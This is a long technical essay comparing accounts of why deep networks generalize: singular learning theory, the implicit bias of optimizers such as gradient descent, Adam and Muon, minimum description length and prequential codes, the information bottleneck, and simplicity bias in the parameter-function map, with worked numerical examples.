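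Drawing the parameter settings is the hardest step. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back toward w*. This sampling is not guaranteed to be unbiased, so the method needs checking against known answers. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that its estimates matched the theoretical values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying part of each step into the next) all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy.

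No one has calculated the true coefficient of a deep nonlinear network, so there is nothing to check those estimates against. They are also sensitive to the sampler's settings. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats the estimates as valid for ranking solutions but warns that correct values are hard to obtain, partly because the sampler can move into another region with lower loss. It uses step sizes chosen by hand. The step sizes in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) differ by a factor of 300 between experiments. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for a whole network, with sampler settings that did not transfer. It also reports a negative estimate for a single inactive unit, although the true coefficient cannot be negative. The invariance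 just described holds for the estimate only when the sampler's steps are rescaled in the way Furman and Lau call proper preconditioning.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who helped bring the theory to deep learning, fairly summarized how far to trust the estimate in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said its absolute values for language models are most likely wrong, but changes in it during training probably reflect something real.

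### The polynomial counterexample

It is tempting to conclude that networks generalize because they are singular. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected that this requires a link between low λ and simple functions, which the theory does not provide. The counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with the target 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant function 1 is the natural guess. But the parameter settings that compute x⁴ set all the long products to zero. Only one factor in each product needs to be zero, so the other factors are free to vary. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lowest λ and that the model is biased toward complicated functions.

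The arithmetic is slightly wrong. If the inputs vary, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, whichever of the five functions is the true one. Each coefficient adds ½ to λ, whether its correct value is 0 or 1, just as a²b² has the same λ as a². So λ is 5/2 for all five functions. They differ only in m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant 1, and the log log n term favors x⁴.

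A smaller model, f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, fixes the example. In this model, the function x⁴ has learning coefficient λ = 1/6 + ½ = 2/3, while the constant function 1 has λ = ½ + ½ = 1. So Skalse was right that the more complicated function can have the lower learning coefficient.

Skalse argued that the failure occurs because the theory abstracts away from the prior and from the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replied that λ does depend on this map, and that the polynomial example works only because it does. He is correct, but the problem remains because the theorems take the map as given and don't explain why a neural network's map should suit real data.

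Murfet's reply in the same thread began by distinguishing λ from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The learning coefficient measures the cost of refining an almost correct setting inside a particular model, so the two can disagree. Murfet then separated two questions that people often run together:

- How can an overparameterized model generalize at all, when the BIC would penalize it so heavily?
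- Why do neural networks, among all such models, generalize on the data we care about?

Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering how generalization is possible, if its assumptions hold in practice. Murfet conceded that it had no deep explanation for why neural networks in particular succeed, and that some expositions had led readers to think it had one. Skalse agreed that this was the criticism.

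They still disagreed about how much the theory contributes. Murfet pointed to a formula for a quantity closer to ordinary test error, L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν measures how much the loss fluctuates under the posterior. The question then becomes why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν. Skalse accepted this as a real reduction but expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly. He also did not find it very mysterious that a Bayesian learner with many parameters can generalize.

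Other participants called the polynomial pathological. They argued that simpler functions in a neural network do tend to leave more freedom, as when four neurons compute a function that three could compute. If a small network generated the data, a larger network would therefore have a low λ at the correct solution. Skalse asked whether this just assumes that the bias of networks matches the world. The argument does assume that small networks describe the world well, which is plausible but not a theorem of singular learning theory. The summary of a later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, nevertheless presents the theory as explaining why networks generalize.

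### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which ends at a single parameter setting, whereas the free energy formula describes a whole posterior and how it moves as n grows. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ lower by 5. The simpler region has the lower free energy while 0.01n is less than 5 log n, or up to about 4,170 examples. After that, the posterior shifts to the more accurate region. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses this trade-off between loss and λ to interpret changes during the training of small language models.

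But during training the number of steps grows, not the number of examples, and no theorem justifies substituting steps for examples. In the AXRP interview, Murfet described the substitution as a guess to test by experiment. The guess is more reasonable when the two possible solutions are similar and close together than when they are far apart, because which of two distant solutions training reaches depends on its whole path.

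A participant in the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory* understood why gradient descent would move toward broad basins, but not why it would move toward the points where several basins cross. Whether it reaches the crossing makes no difference in the model abx, since every point on the two lines computes the same function. It matters when different functions fit the training data and only some of them generalize. Skalse thought the gap was not serious because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet thought it was larger.

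### Do the leading terms dominate at realistic sizes?

The formula may also be inaccurate for a perfectly Bayesian learner, because log n grows slowly. It is 11.5 for 100,000 examples and 27.6 for a trillion. The remainder does not grow with n, but it can grow with the number of parameters, and a few units per parameter would make it as large as λ log n. If the remainders in the example above favored the simpler region by 10, the switch would come at about 5,290 examples rather than 4,170. Murfet said in the interview that the remainder was not negligible at the sample sizes of the toy experiments, although the formula had worked surprisingly well there.

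Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, extended the objection. The theorem fixes the number of parameters and lets the data grow, and in the worst case a guarantee requires a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count. The theorem also requires exact singularities, which tiny imperfections destroy. For example, the excess loss a²b² + 0.000001(a² + b²) has a true λ of 1, as in a regular model. At n = 1,000, the extra term is too small to matter, and the learner behaves as if λ were ½. Its behavior reflects the true value only well beyond a million examples. An estimate of ½ would therefore describe the learner accurately at n = 1,000, even though the λ in the theorem is 1.

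Vaintrob gives two cases in which the theory's prediction fails. The first is a network that learns modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). A mean-field calculation, confirmed by experiments, gives a free energy that depends to first order on how the neurons are distributed, not on any singularity. The second is the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory gives a sharp answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks they decline gradually, and according to Vaintrob, setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong rate of growth for the free energy. Vaintrob still values the measurements of λ̂ but would interpret them as thermodynamic quantities, like heat capacity, which are meaningful with or without singularities.

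The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. One commenter argued that sending the number of examples to infinity is the opposite of overparameterization, and guessed that networks already generalize at sample sizes where the terms the theory neglects as small are still larger than the ones it keeps. A defender replied that the theory concerns how the geometry of the average loss governs learning from finite data. The defender added that physicists routinely rely on similar expansions, and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic answered that one can also calculate the neglected terms.

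Neither side offered such a calculation for a realistic network. Vaintrob's matrix example comes closest because its exact free energy is known, and it counts against the leading terms. But the post omits most of the mathematics, and a single weight matrix is much simpler than a whole network.

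## What accounts based on implicit bias claim

According to implicit bias accounts, a neural network does well on new data because its training procedure favors a particular kind of solution among those that fit the training data. These accounts start from the training procedure, whereas singular learning theory compares solutions by the volume of parameter settings around them.

The simplest case is the linear unit with the training input (1, 2) and the target 5. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so the parameters can move only along that direction, and they stop at the nearest setting with zero loss. If they start at zero, the nearest setting is also the shortest. The solution (1, 2) has length 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). Any linear model behaves this way under squared error, even without a penalty for large weights.

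The general account claims that training reaches a certain kind of solution and that solutions of this kind generalize. Most theorems concern only the first claim. These theorems identify different properties of the solution, such as a large margin, low rank or flatness.

### Maximum-margin convergence

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so u is positive when the answer is correct. The loss keeps falling as u grows but never reaches zero. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent can therefore always lower the loss by making the weights larger, and the weights grow without limit. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights.

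Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. Let ŵ be the shortest weight vector for which every example has u of at least 1. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

For almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The theorem holds from any starting point if the data are separable and the learning rate is constant and small enough.

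This happens because the gradient from each example pulls the weights toward that example with a strength of about e^(−u). If one example's u is 5 larger than another's, its pull is less than 1% as strong. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and the weights become a combination of those examples, as in the maximum-margin solution. The growth is logarithmic because each unit added to u makes the next steps about 2.7 times smaller.

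Suppose the only training example is (1, 0) with the label +1, and the weights start at (0, 1) with a learning rate of 1. The second weight never changes, while the first grows like log t. The weights are about (6.9, 1) after a thousand steps and (13.8, 1) after a million. Those thousandfold extra steps only halve the angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0), from 8.2 to 4.1 degrees. Halving it again would take a trillion steps in total. Between a thousand and a million steps, the loss, which shrinks like 1/t, falls by a factor of a thousand. Because the rate of convergence in direction is tight, *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) regards maximum-margin convergence as essentially an asymptotic result.

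Soudry and colleagues used the slow rate to explain why long training can help even after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory accounts for the rising loss, because larger weights increase the loss on images the network still misclassifies. It explains less of the falling error, because most of the drop came while the network was still making mistakes on its training images. At epoch 400 it misclassified 0.07% of them, and the held-out error was already down to 9.1%.

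The theorem covers linear classifiers. Lyu and Li extended it to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms (added constants), in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. *Position* (2026) cites their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR, in which a smoothed version of the margin kept growing. But the extension guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and a much larger margin may exist elsewhere. Soudry and colleagues add that in a nonlinear network many maximum-margin solutions can have equally small weights, so gradient descent probably has further biases that select among them.

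### How the optimizer changes the solution

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each slope. Its step lowers the loss fastest for a given limit on the largest change to any single weight.

If training starts from zero on a single example, (2, 1), with the label +1, gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1) and sign descent moves them along (1, 1). Both classify the example correctly, but for the new input (1, −1.5), gradient descent gives a positive output and sign descent gives a negative one. Gradient descent maximizes the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights, while sign descent maximizes it relative to their max-norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight.

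Adam divides a running average of each slope by the square root of a running average of the squared slope. When the slopes change slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam acts much like sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam reaches the largest possible max-norm margin when the learning rate decays.

Muon, a newer optimizer also used to train language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it keeps the directions of the gradient's components but sets all their strengths, the singular values, to 1. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that such steps maximize the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon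 on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the results for Adam and Muon to a class of nonlinear networks, again only up to stationary points and with decaying learning rates.

These proofs leave out details of the optimizers people run, and those details can change which separator training reaches. Practical Muon divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and then approximates the ideal step by applying a polynomial five times. Late in training the gradient is far smaller than the constant, so the division multiplies it by a nearly fixed number. The polynomial is almost linear for such small inputs, so the update becomes an ordinary gradient step. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that practical Muon therefore ends at the same separator as gradient descent in linear classification. If the only training input is a matrix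 with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, the ideal method makes the two corresponding weights equal, while the practical one eventually makes the first twice the second. Removing the constant may not restore the ideal result, because a fixed number of polynomial steps can lead to a direction that differs from both.

Adam has a similar constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out when it takes effect. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient steps after a time proportional to the square of log(1/constant). At that point the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. The time needed to get close to the Euclidean solution grows as a power of 1/constant and can be far longer than any real training run.

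Batch size and the learning rate schedule also affect the bias. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives a class of datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean solution if each step uses one example and the max-norm solution if each step uses all of them. SGD has the same bias at every batch size.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) gives the strongest result against a simple account of Adam. With a constant learning rate and a network of more than two layers, the gradients can shrink so fast that Adam's running averages still reflect much older gradients. The relative step sizes of the weights then depend on the history of the run. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no single margin of the usual kind describes where all such runs end, and that the final direction can depend on the starting point. Each run still approaches a stationary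 point of a weighted Euclidean margin, but the weighting depends on the run, so we cannot use this margin to predict the solution from the dataset and the optimizer alone.

"Adam maximizes the max-norm margin" is too general to explain a trained network. A usable claim has to specify the schedule, the batch size, the constants and how long training lasts.

### The low-rank bias of deep linear networks

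The order in which a network learns things may matter as much as the margins it has at the end of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli calculated this order for linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). A linear network with one hidden layer computes W₂W₁x, which a single matrix could also compute, but its training is nonlinear because the two matrices are multiplied together.

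The calculation uses squared error and assumes that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation between inputs and targets then splits into independent components with singular values s. Suppose that the network starts with these components separated and both layers contribute equally to each. The strength u that the network has learned for a component obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

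Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor u appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight. A component therefore grows slowly while it is small, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Learning a component takes roughly τ/s, up to a logarithmic factor.

If two components have s = 10 and s = 1 and both start at u = 0.001, the strong one reaches half its final value at 0.46τ and the weak one at 3.45τ. At time τ the network has learned the strong component almost completely but less than 1% of the weak one, so its overall matrix is very nearly rank one. A model with a single weight matrix, starting from zero, would have learned 63% of each component by then, so under these assumptions the ordering comes from depth.

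Saxe and colleagues found that their solution also matched linear networks with small random starting weights fairly well. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task, though they expected the similarity to depend on the problem. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the bias, including smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier gradients.

In this setting the low rank is temporary. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the network eventually learns every component, including any that represent noise. The bias affects the final solution only if training stops early or the data leave part of the matrix undetermined.

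### A case in which every norm grows

In matrix completion, the training data are some entries of a matrix, and the test is to predict the others, which the training data leave undetermined. Gradient descent on a product W₂W₁ often recovers low-rank matrices well. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, from very small starting weights, it finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues conjectured instead that no norm could describe the outcome in general.

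In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) use a two-by-two matrix to examine whether norms can explain implicit regularization. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry, p, is missing. The nuclear norm and other common norms are smallest at p = 0. For any norm to be close to its minimum, p has to stay within a bounded range.

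Let r be the network's current value for the bottom right entry. The determinant of the network's matrix is pr minus the product of the other two entries. Razin and Cohen showed that the determinant keeps its sign throughout training if the steps are very small and the layers start in balance. Under common random initializations, it starts positive with probability one half. When it does, pr must stay larger than the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1 as the network fits the data. Since r approaches 0, p has to grow without limit, and every norm of the matrix grows with it.

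The rank does the opposite. With p = 0, the matrix has two singular values of 1. With p = 100, they are about 100 and 0.01, so a single component dominates. No exact fit has rank one, but the matrix gets closer to rank one as p grows.

This example shows that gradient descent on deep linear networks does not always select the fit with the smallest norm, whichever norm is chosen. It does not contradict smallest-norm results in particular settings, such as the one for the linear unit, or maximum-margin convergence, which concerns classification and the direction of the weights as they grow. It also does not prove that training minimizes rank in general. Razin and Cohen offer low rank as a more useful interpretation and support it with experiments on one kind of nonlinear network.

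### What the account needs before it predicts generalization

If the bottom right entry is changed from 0 to 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, training ends with a missing entry of at least 100, whereas the smallest nuclear norm would give 0.01. The remaining problem is that whether this low-rank bias helps depends on the true missing entry, which can't be determined from any theorem about gradient descent. The bias helps greatly if the full matrix has rank one, because the missing entry is then exactly 100, but it causes a huge error if the true entry is close to zero.

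The random-label experiment leads to the same conclusion. A linear classifier with enough parameters can also separate randomly labeled examples, and gradient descent then converges to a maximum-margin separator that is useless on new examples.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, give a case where learning the largest components first does harm. They colored images of handwritten digits so that color matched the digit in 99% of the training set. Color dominated the largest components of the images, and the shapes of the digits appeared in smaller ones. Muon, which learns components at more equal rates, improved sooner than two comparison optimizers on test images whose colors did not match the digits. All three were almost perfect on test images with matching colors.

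In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) derived the best bias for a class of linear problems with random Gaussian inputs. This bias depends on the noise in the labels, the variance of the inputs in different directions and the distribution of the true parameters. Predicting generalization from implicit bias therefore requires measurements of the data as well as a theorem about the optimizer. For the low-rank bias, for example, researchers would have to show that the useful patterns in real images or text lie mostly in the large components and the noise in the small ones. Simon and colleagues still describe the benefit of this bias as a hypothesis. Researchers must also show that the optimizer makes a difference, which they can test by using another method to choose among the solutions that fit the training data.

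## What compression accounts claim

Compression accounts involve the data from the start, because a model can shorten the description of a dataset only by capturing some regularity in it. Implicit bias accounts, by contrast, need separate measurements of the data to show that training favors useful solutions. Researchers use "compression" for three different claims. According to the minimum description length (MDL) account, a network generalizes when it gives a short description of the training labels, counting the bits needed to describe the network itself. The information bottleneck account attributes generalization to hidden layers that discard information about the input. The simplicity bias account holds that simple functions take up far more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

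### Two-part codes and random labels

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but only Alice has the labels. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) asked how few bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels. If both have a model that gives the correct label probability p, she can send that label in about −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 takes 3.32. The total over all labels is the usual classification loss, measured in bits.

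Bob cannot train the model himself, because he has no labels. In a two-part code, Alice therefore sends the parameters θ first and then the labels:

description length = L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here L(θ) is the number of bits for the parameters. The MDL principle prefers the model with the smallest total.

Without a model, sending each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, or about 166,000 bits for all 50,000. If the labels are random, all of the roughly 2^166,096 possible labelings are equally likely. In any code that Bob can decode without separators between messages, at most 2^k labelings can have messages of k bits or fewer, so no model has even a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 bits or more.

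A network that memorizes random labels only moves their information into its parameters. Once Bob has the network, he needs almost no further bits to recover the labels, but the parameters must then take about 166,000 bits to send. That is only 0.1 bits per parameter for the small Inception network, so it had ample room to memorize the labels.

The true labels can be compressed, but the obvious ways of sending a network do not compress them. The table gives the number of bits Blier and Ollivier report for CIFAR-10. The two rows for sending parameters directly are lower bounds because they leave out the bits needed to encode the labels.

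| Code | Bits | Relative to using no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 166,000 | 1 |
| Parameters at 32 bits each | over 428 million | over 2,500 |
| Parameters after network compression | over 14 million | over 83 |
| Variational code | 89,000 | 0.54 |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 0.27 |

Unlike a variational code, which sends each parameter only as precisely as necessary, a prequential code sends no parameters. Alice sends Bob the first few labels without a model, and both train the same network on them with the same settings. She then encodes the next block of labels with that network's predictions, and both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself. The network used for the 45,300-bit code had a test accuracy of 93.3%.

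Large networks can compress their training labels despite having so many parameters. In a prequential code, the network predicts each block of labels before training on it, so the code length is a sum of losses on new data. A short code is therefore largely evidence that the network generalizes, and does not explain much about why.

### From a short description to a bound on the error

Short descriptions do imply good performance if we choose the code before seeing the data. A model whose true error is above ε fits n independent examples perfectly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Let δ be the total probability of failure that we accept, and give a model with an L-bit description the share δ2^(−L). These shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all the examples therefore satisfies

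true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an error of at most 13.9% for a model with a 10,000-bit description. At 166,000 bits the bound is 230%, which is uninformative, as it should be for memorized random labels. The bound is also uninformative for the 14-million-bit compressed network, even though that network classifies test images well.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid encoding the parameters directly. The paper defines the regret as the length of the prequential code minus the final network's loss on the same labels, in bits. It proves that, for a deterministic training procedure, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained parameters, under a code that gives short messages to parameters the procedure often produces. The theorem requires a condition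 that can fail when a network underfits or when its parameters almost completely identify the training labels, so it may not cover networks that memorize random labels.

In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalization gap in both loss and errors. An estimate of the information that the weights contain about the training set correlated at only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. But much of the regret's advantage probably comes from its definition, because both the regret and the generalization gap compare losses on new data with the final training loss.

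Their bound on test error is also too weak to explain anything, because it allows every test prediction to be wrong even with a regret of zero. Its code has to specify which images belong to the training set, which takes about 39,000 bits with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. This leaves each description a failure probability smaller than the chance that a random split puts 10,000 errors entirely in the test set.

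The inequality for short descriptions is a theorem, so experiments can refute only the claim that it explains real networks. For a code chosen in advance, the claim would fail if networks with shorter descriptions generalized no better than others with the same training loss. Making the descriptions much longer without affecting test performance would also count against it. A defender can always reply that a shorter code exists, and no algorithm can find the shortest one in general. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a remaining gap between the theory of ideal codes and the description lengths researchers can use for networks. So in practice, we can test the MDL account only one code at a time.

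### Description length and the learning coefficient

Part of the difficulty is deciding how precisely to send each parameter. According to an old argument for flat minima, parameters at these minima need less precision and therefore fewer bits. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) replaced curvature in this argument with the volume of nearly optimal settings, a quantity used in singular learning theory.

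With n examples, the data cannot rule out settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n, so Alice only has to identify a region of parameter space within that tolerance. If the region takes up a share v of the whole space, this takes about −log v units of information (bits if the logarithm is base 2). The share shrinks roughly as (1/n)^λ, so the amount of information grows as λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues proved that there is a two-part code that is longer than the ideal code for the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded remainder. Watanabe's free energy formula has the same complexity terms. For the two excess losses compared earlier, identifying the region at a tolerance of 0.001 takes about 10.3 bits for a² + b² and 2.8 for a²b².

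The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can reproduce the true distribution exactly, which is unrealistic for language. It also shows only that a suitable code exists, not that ordinary compression methods come close to it.

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimated learning coefficients with compressibility in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely and by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher estimated learning coefficients tended to be less compressible. For reduced precision, the relationship was linear over much of training.

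They treat this as an independent check on the estimates, since nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model. It is useful support, but the two measurements are only partly independent, because storing weights less precisely moves them slightly, and the sampler behind the estimate also records how much the loss rises when the weights move. A clear divergence between the two would count against using the estimate as a measure of description length, but agreement doesn't show that either measured quantity causes generalization.

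### The information bottleneck and its two phases

The information bottleneck concerns what a hidden layer keeps of each input. The mutual information I(X; T) is the average number of bits that knowing the layer's values T saves in describing the input X. A good layer should help predict the label Y and keep little else, so the aim is to minimize

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets the value of predicting the label relative to the cost of keeping information about the input.

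Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much information each layer held about the input and the label during training. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers of tanh neurons, at most 12 neurons wide, and learned a binary label for 4,096 possible inputs. They estimated the information by sorting each neuron's values into 30 bins. The layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase.

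Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the noise in SGD. They argued that once the training error is small, the noise makes the weights wander at random and erases details of the input. They believed this compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested each part of this account in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. Using the original code, they reproduced both phases with tanh neurons. With ReLU neurons, information about the input rose throughout training, and the networks still generalized well.

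When a deep linear network is trained on data generated by another linear network, the test error has an exact formula, and so does the mutual information if one assumes noise in the hidden layer. Networks trained this way did not compress. Some generalized well, while others overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

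The noise explanation failed as well. Full-batch gradient descent has no random sampling, yet it compressed tanh networks about as much as SGD did.

The original intuition was partly right. In a task with 30 useful inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network lost information about the irrelevant inputs. This happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input increased.

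### Measuring information in a deterministic network

The mutual information I(X; T) may also not change at all during training. Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that it is infinite for a deterministic tanh network with continuous inputs. If we count only the inputs in a finite dataset, most networks give each one different hidden values, so the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits before and after training.

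Binning the neurons' outputs produces the finite, changing estimates of mutual information. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues show this with a single neuron that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight w. When w is small, the tanh values are close to zero, so they fall into a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When w is very large, almost all the values are near −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. But tanh is invertible, so the exact value still determines the input. With ReLU, the positive values keep spreading over more bins as w grows, and the estimate keeps rising.

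Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had missed compression in ReLU networks because their estimates of mutual information were too weak. Some support for this comes from experiments by Gabrié and colleagues, cited in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), in which compression occurred even with ReLU on tasks that contained irrelevant information. But finding compression in more networks does not establish the causal claim, because compressed networks can overfit. Geiger's survey lists a later study by Schwartz-Ziv and Alemi among those that found no compression and argued against a causal link. The survey concludes that the evidence against a causal link is more convincing than the evidence for one. It also finds that the reported compression often fits a geometric explanation, in which the hidden values shrink or form clusters.

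Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values by training 375 networks whose fully connected hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. They concentrated on layers of about ten neurons or fewer because wider layers need far more data for a reliable estimate. Most of these networks compressed, but more compressed layers were associated with significantly lower accuracy in 12 of 19 comparisons and with significantly higher accuracy in only 4. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose useful information as well as irrelevant information, as in a network that underfits. Their networks are small, but the measurement is most trustworthy in this setting.

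The 2017 claim is refuted as a general explanation of deep learning. Some researchers still defend the two phases or change the quantity measured. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) presents compression as a shift from memorization to abstraction, and *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear compression phases under a new definition where the standard one shows none. A revised claim has to specify which measure it uses and which networks it covers. It would fail if preventing compression made no difference to test performance when the rest of training was kept as similar as possible.

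The bottleneck account would also have to deal with memorization. A network could memorize the label of every training image and pass on only that label, so a hidden layer would keep at most 3.3 bits about each image. The layer would be highly compressed, but the network would have learned nothing useful. Yang and colleagues describe a corrected bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues that adds a term for how strongly the learned layers depend on the training data. They prove that the description length of the parameters limits this term, so the bottleneck account ends up needing something very close to the MDL account.

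### Simple functions in parameter space

Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. In the dispute over singular learning theory, Skalse wanted to study the parameter-function map directly.

Even a single neuron has a bias of this kind. Suppose it outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, where each input is −1 or 1, and we draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from the same Gaussian distribution centered on zero. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. The 6 functions that are constant or depend on only one input each appear with probability 10.8%, and the 8 functions like "and" and "or" each appear with probability 4.4%. The other 2 functions, which test whether the inputs are equal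 or different, never appear.

For larger networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues rely on an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters compute the function f, and K(f) is an approximate measure of its complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound applies to maps that are themselves simple to describe, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that the maps of deep networks are. The bound limits how common a complicated function can be, but a simple function may also be rare. It does not prove that a given map is biased toward simple functions, so that claim needs experimental support.

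A bias toward simple functions matters because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. Seven binary variables give 128 possible inputs and 2^128 functions. After training on 64 of those inputs, 2^64 functions still fit, and half of them give the wrong answer on any given new input. About 2^K functions need K bits to describe, so a probability of about 2^(−K) for each is just enough to keep the complicated functions from dominating because of their number. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues argued, from experiments on Boolean functions, that networks have a bias of about this strength, and that the networks' success also depends on structure in the data.

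This account is related to description length, because Alice and Bob could base a code on P(f). Sending a function would then take −log₂ P(f) bits. For the single neuron, that is 3.2 bits for a constant and 4.5 for "and". As Sterkenburg and colleagues observed about compression bounds, such a code helps only if it gives shorter codewords to the functions that fit real data.

The account also requires that training reach functions roughly in proportion to their probability under random parameters. Researchers can check this by sampling parameters at random until a setting fits the training data. If trained networks regularly computed functions that are very rare in such samples, the map would not explain their success. The account would also fail if removing the bias, for example by changing how the weights are initialized, left generalization on structured data unchanged. It also implies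 that networks should do poorly when the correct function is complicated, so a network that learned complicated functions from as few examples as simple ones would count against it.

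## Deciding whether two theories are rivals

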